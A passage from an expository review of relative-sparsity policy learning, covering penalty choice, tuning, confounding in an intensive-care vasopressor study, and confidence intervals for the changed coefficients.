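In the toy example, suppose the analyst instead estimated b and β together, and the fit of b to the clinicians' decisions were also quadratic, with the same curvature c. The penalty would then pull b and β toward each other. For x₁, b would move from −0.5 to −0.1 while β settled at 0.3, so the change would appear to be 0.4 when it is really 0.8. For x₂, both coefficients would settle at 0.55, and the analyst would tell clinicians that the weight on x₂ had not changed, although their own weight is 0.4.

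Estimating them together causes a further problem. The clinicians' probabilities are the denominators of the importance weights, so an optimiser that could adjust b could raise the estimated value by underestimating how often clinicians gave treatments that had good outcomes. Fixing b first prevents this. However, "unchanged" then means unchanged from an estimate of current care, and clinicians' true weight on a characteristic may differ somewhat from the number the method holds fixed.

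### Why the units matter

The penalty depends on the size of the changes in coefficients, which in turn depends on the units of measurement. For example, some hospitals report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre. One mg/dL is about 88 μmol/L, so changing the coefficient by 0.5 per mg/dL changes the policy exactly as much as changing it by 0.0057 per μmol/L, but the penalty is 88 times as large. With unscaled data, the method would tend to change the coefficients that are small because of their units.

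Weisenthal and colleagues avoid this by dividing each characteristic by its standard deviation, without subtracting its average.

This is a sensible convention, but it still influences the result. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted ordinary lassos to four datasets using two common ways of scaling. The lasso selected different variables depending on the scaling, and in one dataset the five largest coefficients under one method were all zero under the other. They also found that dividing by the standard deviation makes the lasso less likely to select rare yes-or-no characteristics. By their formula, a condition that affects 1% of patients needs an effect about five times as large as one that affects half of them before the lasso selects it. Dividing by the variance removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier.

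None of the nine characteristics in the vasopressor data is binary, so that bias does not arise there, but it would if the analyst added a binary one such as history of heart failure. The standard deviation also depends on which patients are in the data. One standard deviation of MAP is fewer millimetres of mercury among patients who all have low blood pressure than across a whole intensive care unit. The same shift in policy per millimetre then changes the scaled coefficient less, so it is penalized less.

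### Why the penalty does not simply count the changes

If the aim is to change few coefficients, the obvious penalty is a fixed price for each one that changes. Statisticians call this an L0 penalty, and the sum of absolute changes an L1 penalty. The L0 objective is

V(β) − λ × (number of coefficients with β_k ≠ b_k)

Weisenthal and colleagues reject an L0 penalty because maximising value can make coefficients grow without bound. L0 counts a changed coefficient as one change however far it moves, even to infinity, so the penalty doesn't limit that growth.

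Little of the standard of care would remain in such a policy. In the earlier example with a single characteristic, a coefficient of 20 gave a patient with x = 0.5 a 99.995% chance of treatment. Suppose the policy also uses lactate, and this patient's lactate is two standard deviations above average. The clinicians' coefficient of 0.426 adds 0.85 to the log-odds, which raises the chance of treatment only to 99.998%. Lactate no longer has any practical influence, even though its coefficient is unchanged from current care.

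With the L1 penalty, every further unit of change costs another λ. Keeping β = b costs nothing, so the best policy's penalty can never exceed the value it gains, and therefore

‖β − b‖₁ ≤ (V_max − V(b)) / λ

If λ is 5 and no policy could raise the average final MAP by more than 10 mmHg, the coefficients can change by at most 2 in total. The unchanged coefficients still affect the policy's treatment decisions.

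The L1 penalty also limits changes that are worth making. In the toy example, the coefficient on x₁ stops at 0.3, although its best value is 0.7. The policy gets 83% of the possible gain in value over current care, but moving this coefficient all the way to 0.7 would have brought 94% without changing any others. In their follow-up, *Inference for relative sparsity*, Weisenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the original penalty both chooses which coefficients change and shrinks the changes. They use a KL penalty for the shrinking and adaptive weights so that the L1 term mostly chooses the coefficients.

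That revision weakens the case against counting changed coefficients. A KL penalty in the order they use is enough on its own to keep every coefficient finite, so an analyst could combine it with a limit on the number of changes. Counting penalties are slow to optimise when there are many variables, but nine characteristics have only 512 possible sets of changes, and only nine sets change a single coefficient. The objection to L0 is therefore convincing for the 2023 objective, where nothing else restrains the coefficients, but less convincing for the later one.

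### Choosing λ

A small λ gives a policy with high estimated value but many changes from current care, and a large λ reproduces current care. Weisenthal and colleagues choose λ as follows.

1. Set a minimum acceptable value, V_min, below which a new policy would not be worth adopting.
2. Set a target number, C, of coefficients that may change.
3. Set a tolerance, which is the smallest difference between β_k and b_k that counts as a change. Numerical optimisers rarely return two exactly equal numbers.
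4. Fit the policy for a range of λ, and record its estimated value and its number of changed coefficients each time.
5. Choose a λ whose policy meets both the minimum value and the target number.

The toy example gives the following results for five thresholds. The last column is the share of the possible gain over current care.

| Threshold (λ/c) | Suggested coefficients (β) | Coefficients changed | Share of gain |
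|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.65, 0.65, 0.15) | 3 | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 | 94% |
| 0.4 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 1 | 83% |
| 0.8 | (−0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 1 | 52% |
| 1.2 | (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0 | 0% |

If V_min requires 60% of the gain and C is 1, only the threshold of 0.4 qualifies among these five. If V_min requires 90%, no threshold gives an acceptable policy with one change, because a penalty strong enough to hold the coefficient on x₂ in place shrinks the change in the coefficient on x₁ too much. The analyst must then allow a second change or accept a smaller gain. The tolerance can also matter. At a threshold of 0.25, the coefficient on x₂ moves from 0.4 to 0.45, which counts as a change if the tolerance is 0.01 but not if it is 0.1.

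All three numbers are matters of judgement, though the computation is automatic once they are set. V_min depends on how large an improvement would justify asking doctors to work differently, which is a clinical question. C depends on how many changes a doctor can keep in mind. Weisenthal and colleagues connect this to research on cognitive burden, but that research gives no number for intensive care. The tolerance should be too small to matter at the bedside, and how small that is depends on the patient.

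The follow-up uses a simpler rule that does not need C, choosing the largest λ whose policy has an estimated value at least one standard error above that of current care. Weisenthal and colleagues warn that this threshold does not suit every dataset, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. If final MAP has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the standard error for current care is 0.32 mmHg with 1,000 patients and 0.03 mmHg with 100,000. In the larger dataset, a policy could meet the threshold with an improvement too small for any doctor to notice. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest the standard deviation or a percentage increase as alternatives.

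Whichever rule the analyst uses to choose λ, results at that single value don't show how close the decision was. Weisenthal recommends plotting the coefficients and their uncertainty over a fine grid of λ. The plot shows whether a coefficient differs from its standard-of-care value over a wide range of λ or only near the chosen value.

### A simulation with a known answer

No one can tell from hospital records which coefficients ought to change, so Weisenthal and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. Each dataset had 1,000 patients with nine characteristics, two of which were relevant to the decision. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

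The value was 67.60 under the standard of care and 74.12 under the suggested policy, an increase of almost 10%. The method changed the coefficient of one relevant characteristic in 97% of the repetitions and the coefficient of the other in 27%. It changed the coefficient of each irrelevant characteristic in about 10%.

This improved on current care with few changes, but the list of changed coefficients is a less reliable guide to what matters. It left out one of the two relevant characteristics in nearly three quarters of the repetitions, although a method designed to make few changes will leave some out. False changes are harder to excuse. Each of the seven irrelevant characteristics had about a 10% chance of being on the list, which gives an average of 0.7 false changes per dataset. If the errors were independent, about half of the datasets would have at least one. A hospital has only one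 dataset, and its doctors would be given an explanation for every change on the list, including any false ones.

### How much does one changed coefficient explain?

Statistics Views' *Lay Abstract for Statistics in Medicine Article* illustrates the intended result with a policy that considers many patient characteristics but differs from the standard of care "only in its emphasis on heart rate". For a logistic policy, there is an exact sense in which this is a full explanation. The difference between the two policies' log-odds of treatment is

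βᵀs − bᵀs = Σ_k (β_k − b_k) s_k

and every unchanged coefficient drops out of the sum. If only the weight on heart rate has changed, two patients with the same heart rate have their odds of treatment multiplied by the same factor, however much they differ otherwise.

However, changing one coefficient can alter the treatment of every patient. In the toy example, the weight on x₁ rises by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of treatment by about 2.2 for each standard deviation of x₁. Weisenthal and colleagues do not subtract the average when they scale, so s_k is measured in standard deviations from zero, and few vital signs are near zero. If a characteristic's average is five standard deviations above zero, raising its coefficient by 0.8 with everything else fixed multiplies the average patient's odds of treatment by about 55, which turns a 10% chance of treatment into 86%. Describing this policy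 as "more emphasis on x₁" would be misleading, since its main effect is to treat far more people. A doctor needs the treatment probabilities as well as the list of coefficients to learn how much care changes.

Odds are also hard to turn into probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 2.2 raises a patient's probability from 10% to 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) give a similar example from lending in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*. The same coefficient raises one applicant's risk from 10% to 36% and another's from 25% to 62.5%, which is past the cut-off for high risk. In their study with 36 participants, even skilled people could not reliably use the coefficients of small logistic models to work out what the models would predict.

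The participants did much better when Dervovic and colleagues replaced the S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. Dividing a coefficient by 5.2 then gives the approximate change in probability, so 0.8 becomes about 15 percentage points. This could help a hospital explain a relatively sparse policy, although the approximation is poor near 0 and 1. The straight line should not replace the fitted standard-of-care policy in the calculations, because it gives some treatments a probability of exactly zero, and importance weighting divides by that probability.

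An explanation of what has changed also relies on the doctor knowing the starting point. The coefficients b describe the average behaviour of many clinicians, none of whom treats patients by adding up nine weighted measurements. A doctor who already pays more attention to heart rate than most colleagues do may find that the new policy is close to their current practice. They also still need all nine coefficients, including the eight that have not changed, to predict what the policy will recommend for a particular patient.

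Research on simpler models gives mixed support to the idea that fewer numbers help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. People were better at predicting what a model would do when it had few inputs and they could see its workings. But they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped, and seeing the workings made them worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that a simpler type of model is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, which depends instead on the mental effort the model demands. A short list of differences from familiar practice may demand less effort than a complete model, which is the hope behind relative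 sparsity, but both papers concern whole models and their experiments did not test this.

### Correlated characteristics

The claim that a particular coefficient changed is weaker when several characteristics carry similar information, as urine output and creatinine do about kidney function. If two scaled characteristics were almost identical, raising either coefficient by 0.8 or both by 0.4 would give nearly the same policy and the same penalty, 0.8λ. Chance variation in the data would then determine which coefficients change.

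In such cases the lasso tends to pick one of the two at random, as Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025) explain in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*. If an irrelevant variable is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may fail to tell it apart from them, however much data there is and whatever the penalty weight. Problems can arise even with three variables. Nouraie and colleagues describe a proof by Faletto and Bien for a case where two variables are important and almost interchangeable and the third matters less. When an analyst runs the lasso on many random subsamples of a large dataset, it selects each important variable about half the time and the less important one almost always. Ranking the variables by how often the lasso selects them would therefore put the least important one first.

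These results are for linear regression, but relative sparsity uses the same kind of penalty on the differences from b, so it has the same weakness. This may barely affect the recommendations, since either characteristic leads to nearly the same policy, but it does make the explanation worse. One hospital might tell its doctors to pay more attention to creatinine and another to urine output, even though their data support both equally well.

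Statisticians have proposed several ways to make selection among correlated variables more stable. Nouraie and colleagues transform the variables to remove the correlation. The drawback for a treatment policy is that a doctor would have to interpret a change in, for example, "the part of creatinine that urine output does not predict". *A Stable Lasso* (2025) keeps the original variables and gives each its own penalty, based on a ranking that allows for correlation. That would fit relative sparsity better, since each coefficient would still belong to a measurement that doctors recognise. Takada and Fujisawa found that their penalty also makes selection more stable, but this depends on combining a pull towards the earlier estimate with a pull towards zero, and relative sparsity has only one of the two.

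### Policies that are not straight lines

A logistic policy also assumes that the log-odds of treatment rise or fall steadily with each characteristic. Medicine has many exceptions. For example, a very slow and a very fast heart rate can both be danger signs, but a single coefficient for heart rate cannot make treatment more likely at both extremes.

Weisenthal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest basis expansions to get around it. The analyst adds new columns to the data, such as the square of heart rate or the product of heart rate and lactate, and gives each its own coefficient. The policy can then capture curved relationships, or let the effect of one measurement depend on another. The policy still uses a weighted sum, so the objective and the penalty stay the same.

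This makes the policy more flexible, but it makes a sparse difference harder to interpret. Changing how the policy responds to heart rate may now require changing two or three coefficients, so a target of C = 1 no longer means one characteristic. A change in the coefficient on squared heart rate is also hard to understand without plotting the curve. The new columns are also highly correlated with the old ones, which makes the lasso's choice between them close to arbitrary. For example, heart rates spread evenly between 60 and 140 beats per minute have a correlation of 0.99 with their squares. Subtracting the average before squaring would remove most of that correlation. The analyst could also use a penalty that changes either all the terms for a characteristic or none of them, and then count characteristics instead of coefficients.

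## One vasopressor decision in intensive care

In their first paper, Weisenthal and colleagues tried relative sparsity on real hospital records, using the vasopressor decision from the running example. The resulting policy differs from current care only in the coefficient on MAP, but that coefficient moved in a direction that is hard to reconcile with how doctors use the drug.

### Why vasopressors

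The researchers chose vasopressors because practice varies, trials had not established when to give them, and the side effects can be serious. The drugs can severely reduce blood flow to the bowel or fingers and disturb the heart's rhythm.

Clinicians differed in how often they started a vasopressor in the survey *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management*. Of the 498 respondents who answered all six of its sepsis cases, 3 never started one and 134 started one every time.

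Lee, Kothari and colleagues (2012), in *Interrogating a clinical database to study treatment of hypotension*, attribute this variation largely to clinicians' preferences and to circumstances such as whether a doctor is at the bedside and how many patients each nurse has. Such variation is useful for policy learning because it has little to do with the patients' condition. Futoma and colleagues point to another source, the many possible causes of low blood pressure. If the data don't include the cause, this variation can bias the analysis.

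### The design

Of 4,715 patients in the medical intensive care unit, 7 left too early, so the data cover 4,708. A patient enters the data at the first MAP below 60 mmHg. Lee, Kothari and colleagues used a similar threshold in an earlier version of the database, because below about 60 mmHg several organs can no longer regulate their own blood flow, which then depends directly on blood pressure.

The analysis uses the latest value of each of the nine characteristics listed earlier, as of 15 minutes after entry. The decision covers the next 15 minutes, so the reward is the MAP 30 minutes after entry.

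All nine characteristics describe how ill the patient is, and none records the cause of the low blood pressure or the treatment so far. Some values are also older than the study design implies, because hospitals do not repeat blood tests every 15 minutes. Where a value was missing, Weisenthal and colleagues used the patient's last result or the median.

The patient described earlier, whose MAP went from 58 to 48 to 53, was started on a vasopressor soon after the reading of 58, so the drug was already running when the MAP reached 48. Clinicians were then deciding whether to continue the drug, but the analysis treats this like a decision to start it. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the drug lowered the patient's MAP by 10 mmHg in the first 15 minutes and raised it by 5 in the next 15. More likely, the patient was deteriorating at first, and then the drug, or something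 else the staff did, began to work. The analysis has to separate these possibilities by comparing the patient with others who had similar measurements and did not receive the drug. It also assumes that a dose given in one 15-minute interval no longer affects MAP at the end of the next, an assumption that Weisenthal and colleagues later called perhaps overly simplified.

### A gain of 2.4 mmHg

Weisenthal and colleagues repeated the analysis over 100 random splits of the data. Of the nine coefficients, only the one on MAP stayed different from its standard-of-care value. The estimated average final MAP was 57.46 mmHg under current care and 59.89 mmHg under the suggested policy, a gain of 2.43 mmHg.

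For an average over all patients, this is a large effect. A patient whose treatment stays the same gains nothing, so the whole increase must come from those whose treatment changes. If the policy changed treatment for one patient in five, those patients would have to gain an average of 12 mmHg. If it changed treatment for half, they would have to gain about 5. The average does not show which patients gain, or whether their pressure had been dangerously low. Even after the increase, the average pressure is slightly below the threshold of 60 mmHg for including patients in the data, and the analysis ends 15 minutes after the decision.

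Several randomised trials have tested whether patients with septic shock do better with higher blood pressure targets than with lower ones. In SEPSISPAM, a target of 80 to 85 mmHg gave no better outcomes than one of 65 to 70. The review *Vasopressor Therapy* attributes this to differences between patients, some of whom needed the higher pressure while others did not. OPTPRESS compared the same two targets in patients aged 65 and over at 29 Japanese hospitals and also showed no mortality benefit, according to *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*. Long and Gottlieb (2026) review the evidence in *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* and report that 28-day mortality was 3.4 percentage points higher under higher targets, with no difference at 90 days.

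These results do not apply directly to a rise from 57 to 60, because SEPSISPAM and OPTPRESS compared pressures of 65 and above. Organs depend most on pressure in that lower range, so a rise there could matter more. But the trials show that a policy can raise blood pressure without saving lives.

Lee, Kothari and colleagues found a sharper conflict between the two goals in the earlier version of the database. Among patients with a single episode of low blood pressure, those who received vasopressors or related drugs had much lower odds of that episode lasting over an hour (odds ratio 0.29). They also had higher odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 2.44, after adjustment for how likely each patient was to receive the drugs) and of a rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney damage (1.44). The deaths are weak evidence of harm, because doctors give these drugs to sicker patients and the adjustment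 may not have fully accounted for this. Even so, an analyst who learned a policy from these records would probably judge the drugs effective when rewarding blood pressure but dangerous when rewarding survival.

### The coefficient with the wrong sign

The coefficient on MAP is negative in the clinicians' policy, meaning that clinicians treat more readily when pressure is lower, as one would expect with a drug meant to raise blood pressure. When Weisenthal and colleagues removed the penalty and maximised estimated value alone, the coefficient became positive. Taken literally, the unconstrained policy gives the drug more readily to patients with higher pressure.

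The suggested policy lies between the two, with a MAP coefficient near zero. For two patients who differ only in blood pressure, it recommends the drug with almost the same probability. The coefficient is near zero because the penalty limited how far it moved from a negative value toward a positive one, so it is not evidence that starting pressure is irrelevant. A smaller λ would have let the coefficient move further in the positive direction.

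Weisenthal and colleagues offer two explanations. One is an unmeasured confounder, the cause of the low pressure. In sepsis, pressure falls because blood vessels relax, and a vasopressor directly counteracts this. A bleeding patient has too little blood and mainly needs fluids or a transfusion. Doctors usually know or suspect the cause, but the nine characteristics do not include it.

An invented example shows how this could reverse the sign. Suppose the drug raises final MAP by 4 mmHg in patients who start at 50 and by 2 mmHg in those who start at 58, whatever the cause of their low pressure. Doctors give it mostly to patients with sepsis. They give blood to patients with severe bleeding, whose pressure then recovers quickly with or without a vasopressor.

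| Starting MAP | Cause | Patients | Received vasopressor | Final MAP without it | Final MAP with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sepsis | 100 | 80 | 52 | 56 |
| 50 | Bleeding | 100 | 20 | 62 | 66 |
| 58 | Sepsis | 100 | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| 58 | Bleeding | 100 | 10 | 60 | 62 |

An analyst who cannot see the cause compares treated with untreated patients at each starting pressure. Among patients who start at 50 mmHg, the treated end at 58 on average and the untreated at 60, because most of the untreated patients were bleeding and received blood. The drug therefore appears to lower pressure by 2 mmHg, although it raises it by 4. Among patients who start at 58, the cause doesn't affect the outcome, and the analyst correctly finds a benefit of 2. According to these records, the best policy is to treat patients who start at 58 and leave those who start at 50 untreated.

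The policy's value, as estimated from the records, is also wrong. The estimate has the policy raising the average final MAP from 59.9 to 61.0 mmHg, but the policy would actually lower it to 59.5. In this example, the missing cause produces both the reversed sign and the apparent gain.

Nobody knows whether something similar happened in the real data, but the amount of fluid a patient had already received is a plausible candidate besides the cause itself. In the clinician survey, it had the largest association with the decision to start a vasopressor. *Modeling of Usual Care*, a study of septic patients with low blood pressure at one medical centre, also found that patients who had received more fluid were more likely to need a vasopressor. A patient who has just begun to receive fluid may recover without the drug, while one whose pressure is still low after several litres is sicker. Giving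 the drug more often to sicker patients would make it look worse than it is. Unlike a doctor's suspicion about the cause, the volume of fluid is in the database, and Futoma and colleagues used it to define the treatments in their own study of MIMIC-III.

### A reward that leaves out harm

The other explanation is that the clinicians were right and the reward, which leaves out death and organ damage, was wrong. Clinicians may hold back when pressure is only slightly low because a few extra millimetres of mercury are not worth the risk of side effects. The reward does not penalize that risk, so their restraint, which is greatest among the patients with higher pressure, looks like a mistake.

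This explains why the MAP coefficient would rise towards zero. It does not fully explain why the coefficient would become positive, because a policy that treats everyone does not treat patients with higher pressure more often than the rest.

The model's apparent lack of an intercept may be the missing step. A logistic model normally includes this constant, which sets the overall rate of treatment. The formula βᵀs has none, and in their follow-up Weisenthal and colleagues count nine free parameters for nine characteristics. If there is no intercept, something else has to raise the overall treatment rate, and MAP is well suited to doing so because every patient's MAP is far above zero.

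Suppose that MAP averages 57 mmHg with a standard deviation of 8, so the average patient is about seven standard deviations above zero. Raising the scaled MAP coefficient by 0.1 then doubles this patient's odds of treatment. For a patient whose MAP is 65, the odds rise only slightly more, by a factor of 2.25, so the main effect is again a general increase in treatment. If lactate averages one standard deviation above zero, its coefficient would have to change by 0.7 to produce the same general increase, and the penalty would be seven times as large. Relative sparsity would therefore tend to select MAP even if starting pressure were unrelated to who benefits from treatment.

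On this reading, the positive coefficient in the unconstrained policy may only reflect a tendency to treat almost everyone, which a reward that ignores side effects would favour if the drug usually raises pressure. An analyst could check this with the existing data by adding an intercept, letting it change freely, and seeing whether the MAP coefficient still reverses. Plotting treatment probability against starting pressure under each policy would show whether the suggested policy shifts treatment towards patients with higher pressure or just treats more people.

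Another check is to test several rewards, as *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) did with 11,739 patient records from MIMIC-III. One reward combined MAP with urine output, another used the estimated probability of death, and the third depended only on whether the patient survived intensive care. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* also compared policies learned with different rewards and found them largely similar. These policies, like the clinicians, recommended treatment less often for groups of patients with higher average MAP. The reversal therefore does not appear in every learned policy for low blood pressure, which is a reason to suspect the particular reward, model or set of characteristics behind it.

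### What the sparse form contributed

Relative sparsity made the problem easy to see. Because only one coefficient changed, a doctor who knows nothing about importance weighting can ask why the policy gives less weight to blood pressure in decisions about a blood pressure drug. Under a KL penalty alone, all nine coefficients would have changed, and the other eight changes might have partly offset or hidden the change in the MAP coefficient.

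The doctor needs to know the direction of the change. The lay abstract in Statistics Views describes a policy that improves final blood pressure and differs from current care only in the emphasis it puts on initial blood pressure. The description is accurate, but many readers would probably assume the policy puts more emphasis on low pressure.

Sparsity does not show whether the change is right, because a real discovery about which patients respond to vasopressors would also appear as a single changed coefficient. Agreement across the 100 splits makes it less likely that MAP was selected by chance, but every split comes from the same records. If doctors treated patients according to an unrecorded cause, the same error would appear in every split.

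A changed coefficient also doesn't show where the error came from. In the invented example, the hospital measured MAP correctly, so a doctor who examined only how it measures blood pressure would find no fault. The analyst didn't know what caused the low pressure, and the effect of that missing information appeared in the MAP coefficient because the analyst could see MAP.

### What to do about a suspicious change

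The most direct remedy that Weisenthal and colleagues suggest is to collect the missing confounder and run the analysis again. Diagnosis codes could be a starting point for identifying the cause of low blood pressure, but they may not be enough, because Lee, Kothari and colleagues still found an association between the drugs and death (odds ratio 2.84) when they looked only at the 354 patients with a code for sepsis. Hospitals also usually assign these codes after discharge, so a bedside policy could not rely on them. It would need the doctor's working diagnosis at the time, which may appear only in written notes.

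Another option is to accept less value and use a larger λ, which would keep the MAP coefficient nearer to the clinicians' negative one. Since this is the only coefficient that changed, the policy would then recommend little change from current care. But if the estimated gain is partly an artefact, giving up some of it may not leave patients any worse off.

The researchers could also redefine the decision, for example by studying only patients with septic shock who have already received a set amount of fluid, and by separating starting the drug from continuing it. The patients would then be more alike in relevant ways, but there would be fewer of them. A reward that stops rising at 65 mmHg, like the one Futoma and colleagues used, would remove the incentive to raise blood pressure more than necessary, but it would still leave out side effects.

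None of this can prove that the policy is better than current care, and Weisenthal and colleagues also propose a randomised trial. If final MAP has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, a trial with about 270 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.43 mmHg. That trial would test whether the policy raises blood pressure, which matters less than whether it reduces deaths. In Lee, Kothari and colleagues' data, 12.9% of patients died in hospital. A trial would need about 4,100 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall of two percentage points from that rate.

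## Two vasopressor decisions: confidence intervals for the changed coefficient

The one-decision study estimated that the new MAP coefficient was near zero but gave no margin of error, so a doctor could not tell how strongly the data supported the change. *Inference for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and revised in February 2026) provides a margin of error and extends the method from one vasopressor decision to two.

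### A finite target

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, so the true value must be finite. The coefficients that maximise V alone are infinite, because the best policy always or never treats. The relative sparsity penalty keeps them finite, but it also pulls every estimate towards current care. Statisticians usually remove this pull before computing an interval, either by letting the penalty fade as the sample grows or by dropping it once they have chosen the variables. Here, either approach would leave only V to maximise, so the true coefficients would be infinite again.

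Weisenthal and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty that stays in place throughout:

V(β) − γ KL(π_b‖π_β) − λ Σ_k w_k |β_k − b_k|

If γ is above zero, the first two terms have a finite maximum, at coefficients β_γ. The confidence intervals are for these coefficients. Because γ is part of the definition of β_γ, a different γ gives a different true value. In most statistical work, by contrast, a penalty reduces noise in the estimate of something that does not depend on the penalty.

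The KL term sets how far the policy moves from current care. The weighted L1 term is meant only to choose which coefficients change, but it also shrinks the changes a little.

### Adaptive weights

The weights w_k make the L1 penalty light for coefficients that clearly need to change and heavy for the rest. The analyst first maximises V − γKL with all coefficients free, which gives a pilot estimate of β_γ, and then sets

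w_k = 1 / |β_γ,k − b_k|^δ

With δ = 0, every coefficient has the same weight, and a larger δ makes the weights more unequal. This weighting comes from the adaptive lasso, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006 for ordinary regression.

In the earlier toy example, the best coefficients were 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 away from current care. If the pilot estimate gives the same distances and δ = 1, the weights are 0.83, 3.3 and 10. At λ/c = 0.1, the thresholds for the three coefficients are 0.08, 0.33 and 1. The first coefficient moves from −0.5 to 0.62, close to its best value of 0.7, and the other two don't change. This policy gets 93% of the possible gain by changing one coefficient, compared with at most 88% for any single-change policy under equal weights.

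The weights depend on the accuracy of the pilot estimate. If chance puts the pilot value of an irrelevant coefficient far from b, that coefficient gets a light penalty and may end up on the list of changes. Weisenthal and colleagues warn that the adaptive lasso can behave unpredictably in finite samples, and they recommend trying several values of δ. Zou used 0.5, 1 and 2. In the toy example, the heaviest weight is 12 times the lightest with δ = 1 and 144 times with δ = 2, so errors in the pilot estimate matter more with the larger δ.

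### Selecting on one half of the patients, estimating on the other

An analyst who picks the coefficient that moved most and then computes its interval from the same patients will be overconfident. Suppose none of nine coefficients should change, and the analyst tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one looks significant, and the analyst will report that one.

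Weisenthal and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample:

1. Divide the patients into two halves, and divide the first half again into a training quarter and a test quarter.
2. In the training quarter, fit the policy for three values of γ, three of δ and ten of λ. Estimate the value of each policy in the test quarter as well.
3. Choose γ and δ by looking at how variable the coefficients are. Then choose the largest λ whose policy has an estimated value at least one standard error above that of current care. This determines which coefficients may change.
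4. In the second half of the patients, drop the L1 penalty, maximise V − γKL over the selected coefficients only, and compute their confidence intervals.

In ordinary regression, the analyst would delete the unselected variables before the last step. Here they stay in the policy with their standard-of-care coefficients:

π(treat | s) = expit(Σ_selected β_k s_k + Σ_unselected b_k s_k)

The estimate of b now appears in the numerator of the importance weights, through the unselected coefficients, as well as in the denominator. The variance formula therefore has to allow for errors in b in both places. The value estimate uses self-normalised weights, because the plain weighted average is too unstable with more than one decision.

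Fixing the other coefficients can also shift the target. When only the MAP coefficient is free, its target is its best value with the other eight fixed at b. If the characteristics are correlated, this may differ from its target with all nine free.

With sample splitting, only half of the patients contribute to the interval. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (Perry, Panigrahi and Witten, 2026) proposes dividing the information instead of the patients. If X is normally distributed with a known variance σ², and the analyst generates random noise W with the same variance, then X + W and X − W are independent. The analyst can use one for selection and the other for inference. Each has a variance of 2σ², the same as an average over half of the sample, so this version is no more precise than splitting. But every patient contributes to both steps, which could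 matter when a few patients carry most of the weight and a random split would use each of them in only one step. Relative sparsity would be a harder case than ordinary regression, because the analyst also has to estimate b.

Weisenthal and colleagues themselves suggest replacing the single split with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the patients.

### What the theorems guarantee

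The first theorem concerns V − γKL without the L1 term. As the number of patients grows, the estimated coefficients approach β_γ, and their errors approach a normal distribution. For a single free coefficient, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(1/n) × H⁻² × average of (z_i + X q_i)²

H is the curvature of the objective at its maximum, and z_i is patient i's contribution to the slope. X q_i corrects for the error in b, where q_i is the patient's contribution to that error and X is how much the slope changes when b does. If the objective is nearly flat, H is small and the interval is wide. The KL penalty adds curvature, which is one reason a larger γ makes the estimates more stable.

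The theorem needs the four causal assumptions behind importance weighting, with the condition on confounders now applying at each decision. It also assumes the following:

- The clinicians' decisions follow the logistic model, depend only on the patient's current state, and use the same coefficients each time.
- Patient characteristics and rewards are bounded. This is reasonable for blood pressure, but a reward that counted death as infinitely bad would break it.
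- One set of coefficients is strictly better than every other. This could fail if giving the drug first and then stopping were exactly as good as waiting and then giving it.

The second theorem adds the L1 term. If λ grows with the sample size at a suitable rate, the penalty eventually stops affecting the coefficients that truly differ from current care, and their estimates are again approximately normal. The remaining coefficients settle at the standard-of-care estimates. For example, when δ = 1 and the value is a total over patients, λ has to grow without limit but more slowly than √n.

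"Truly differ" means that β_γ differs from b, and a KL penalty generally changes every coefficient at least slightly. With unlimited data, the method would therefore select all nine characteristics, except any that the benefit of treatment does not depend on. A short list from a real hospital may mean only that the sample was too small to detect the other differences, so a coefficient "set to b" does not show that clinicians already use the right weight.

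The theorem also matters for the plots that analysts use to choose γ and δ, which show each coefficient over a range of λ with a shaded band for its uncertainty. In the original plots, the bands came from the formula for freely moving coefficients, so they were poor estimates wherever the penalty had pushed a coefficient back to its standard-of-care value. Weisenthal's 2026 follow-up corrects this by basing the variance on which coefficients the method has selected at each λ. The new estimates are better controlled near current care in the simulations with small γ and in nearly all of the hospital plots. The final confidence intervals do not change, because they come from the second half of the patients, where the analyst has already removed the L1 penalty.

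### Testing the intervals on simulated patients

Weisenthal and colleagues simulated patients with two characteristics and two decisions to check whether the intervals contain the target as often as they should. The clinicians' coefficients were −0.3 and 0.2. The reward for treating a patient was minus the second characteristic, so the best policy treats only when that characteristic is negative, which corresponds to a coefficient of minus infinity on it.

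In one simulated dataset, the method gave the second characteristic a coefficient of −0.129 (95% interval −0.261 to 0.003), compared with 0.189 (0.066 to 0.312) under current care. A coefficient has changed if it differs from the clinicians' coefficient, whether or not it differs from zero. Here the two intervals do not overlap, although the first just includes zero.

The researchers then repeated the second step 500 times, each time with 500 patients. Because they had written the reward function, they could calculate the target almost exactly, without importance weights.

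| γ | Target coefficient | Average estimate | Average length of interval | Intervals containing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −6.33 | −6.35 | 2.82 | 98% |
| 3 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.27 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 93% |

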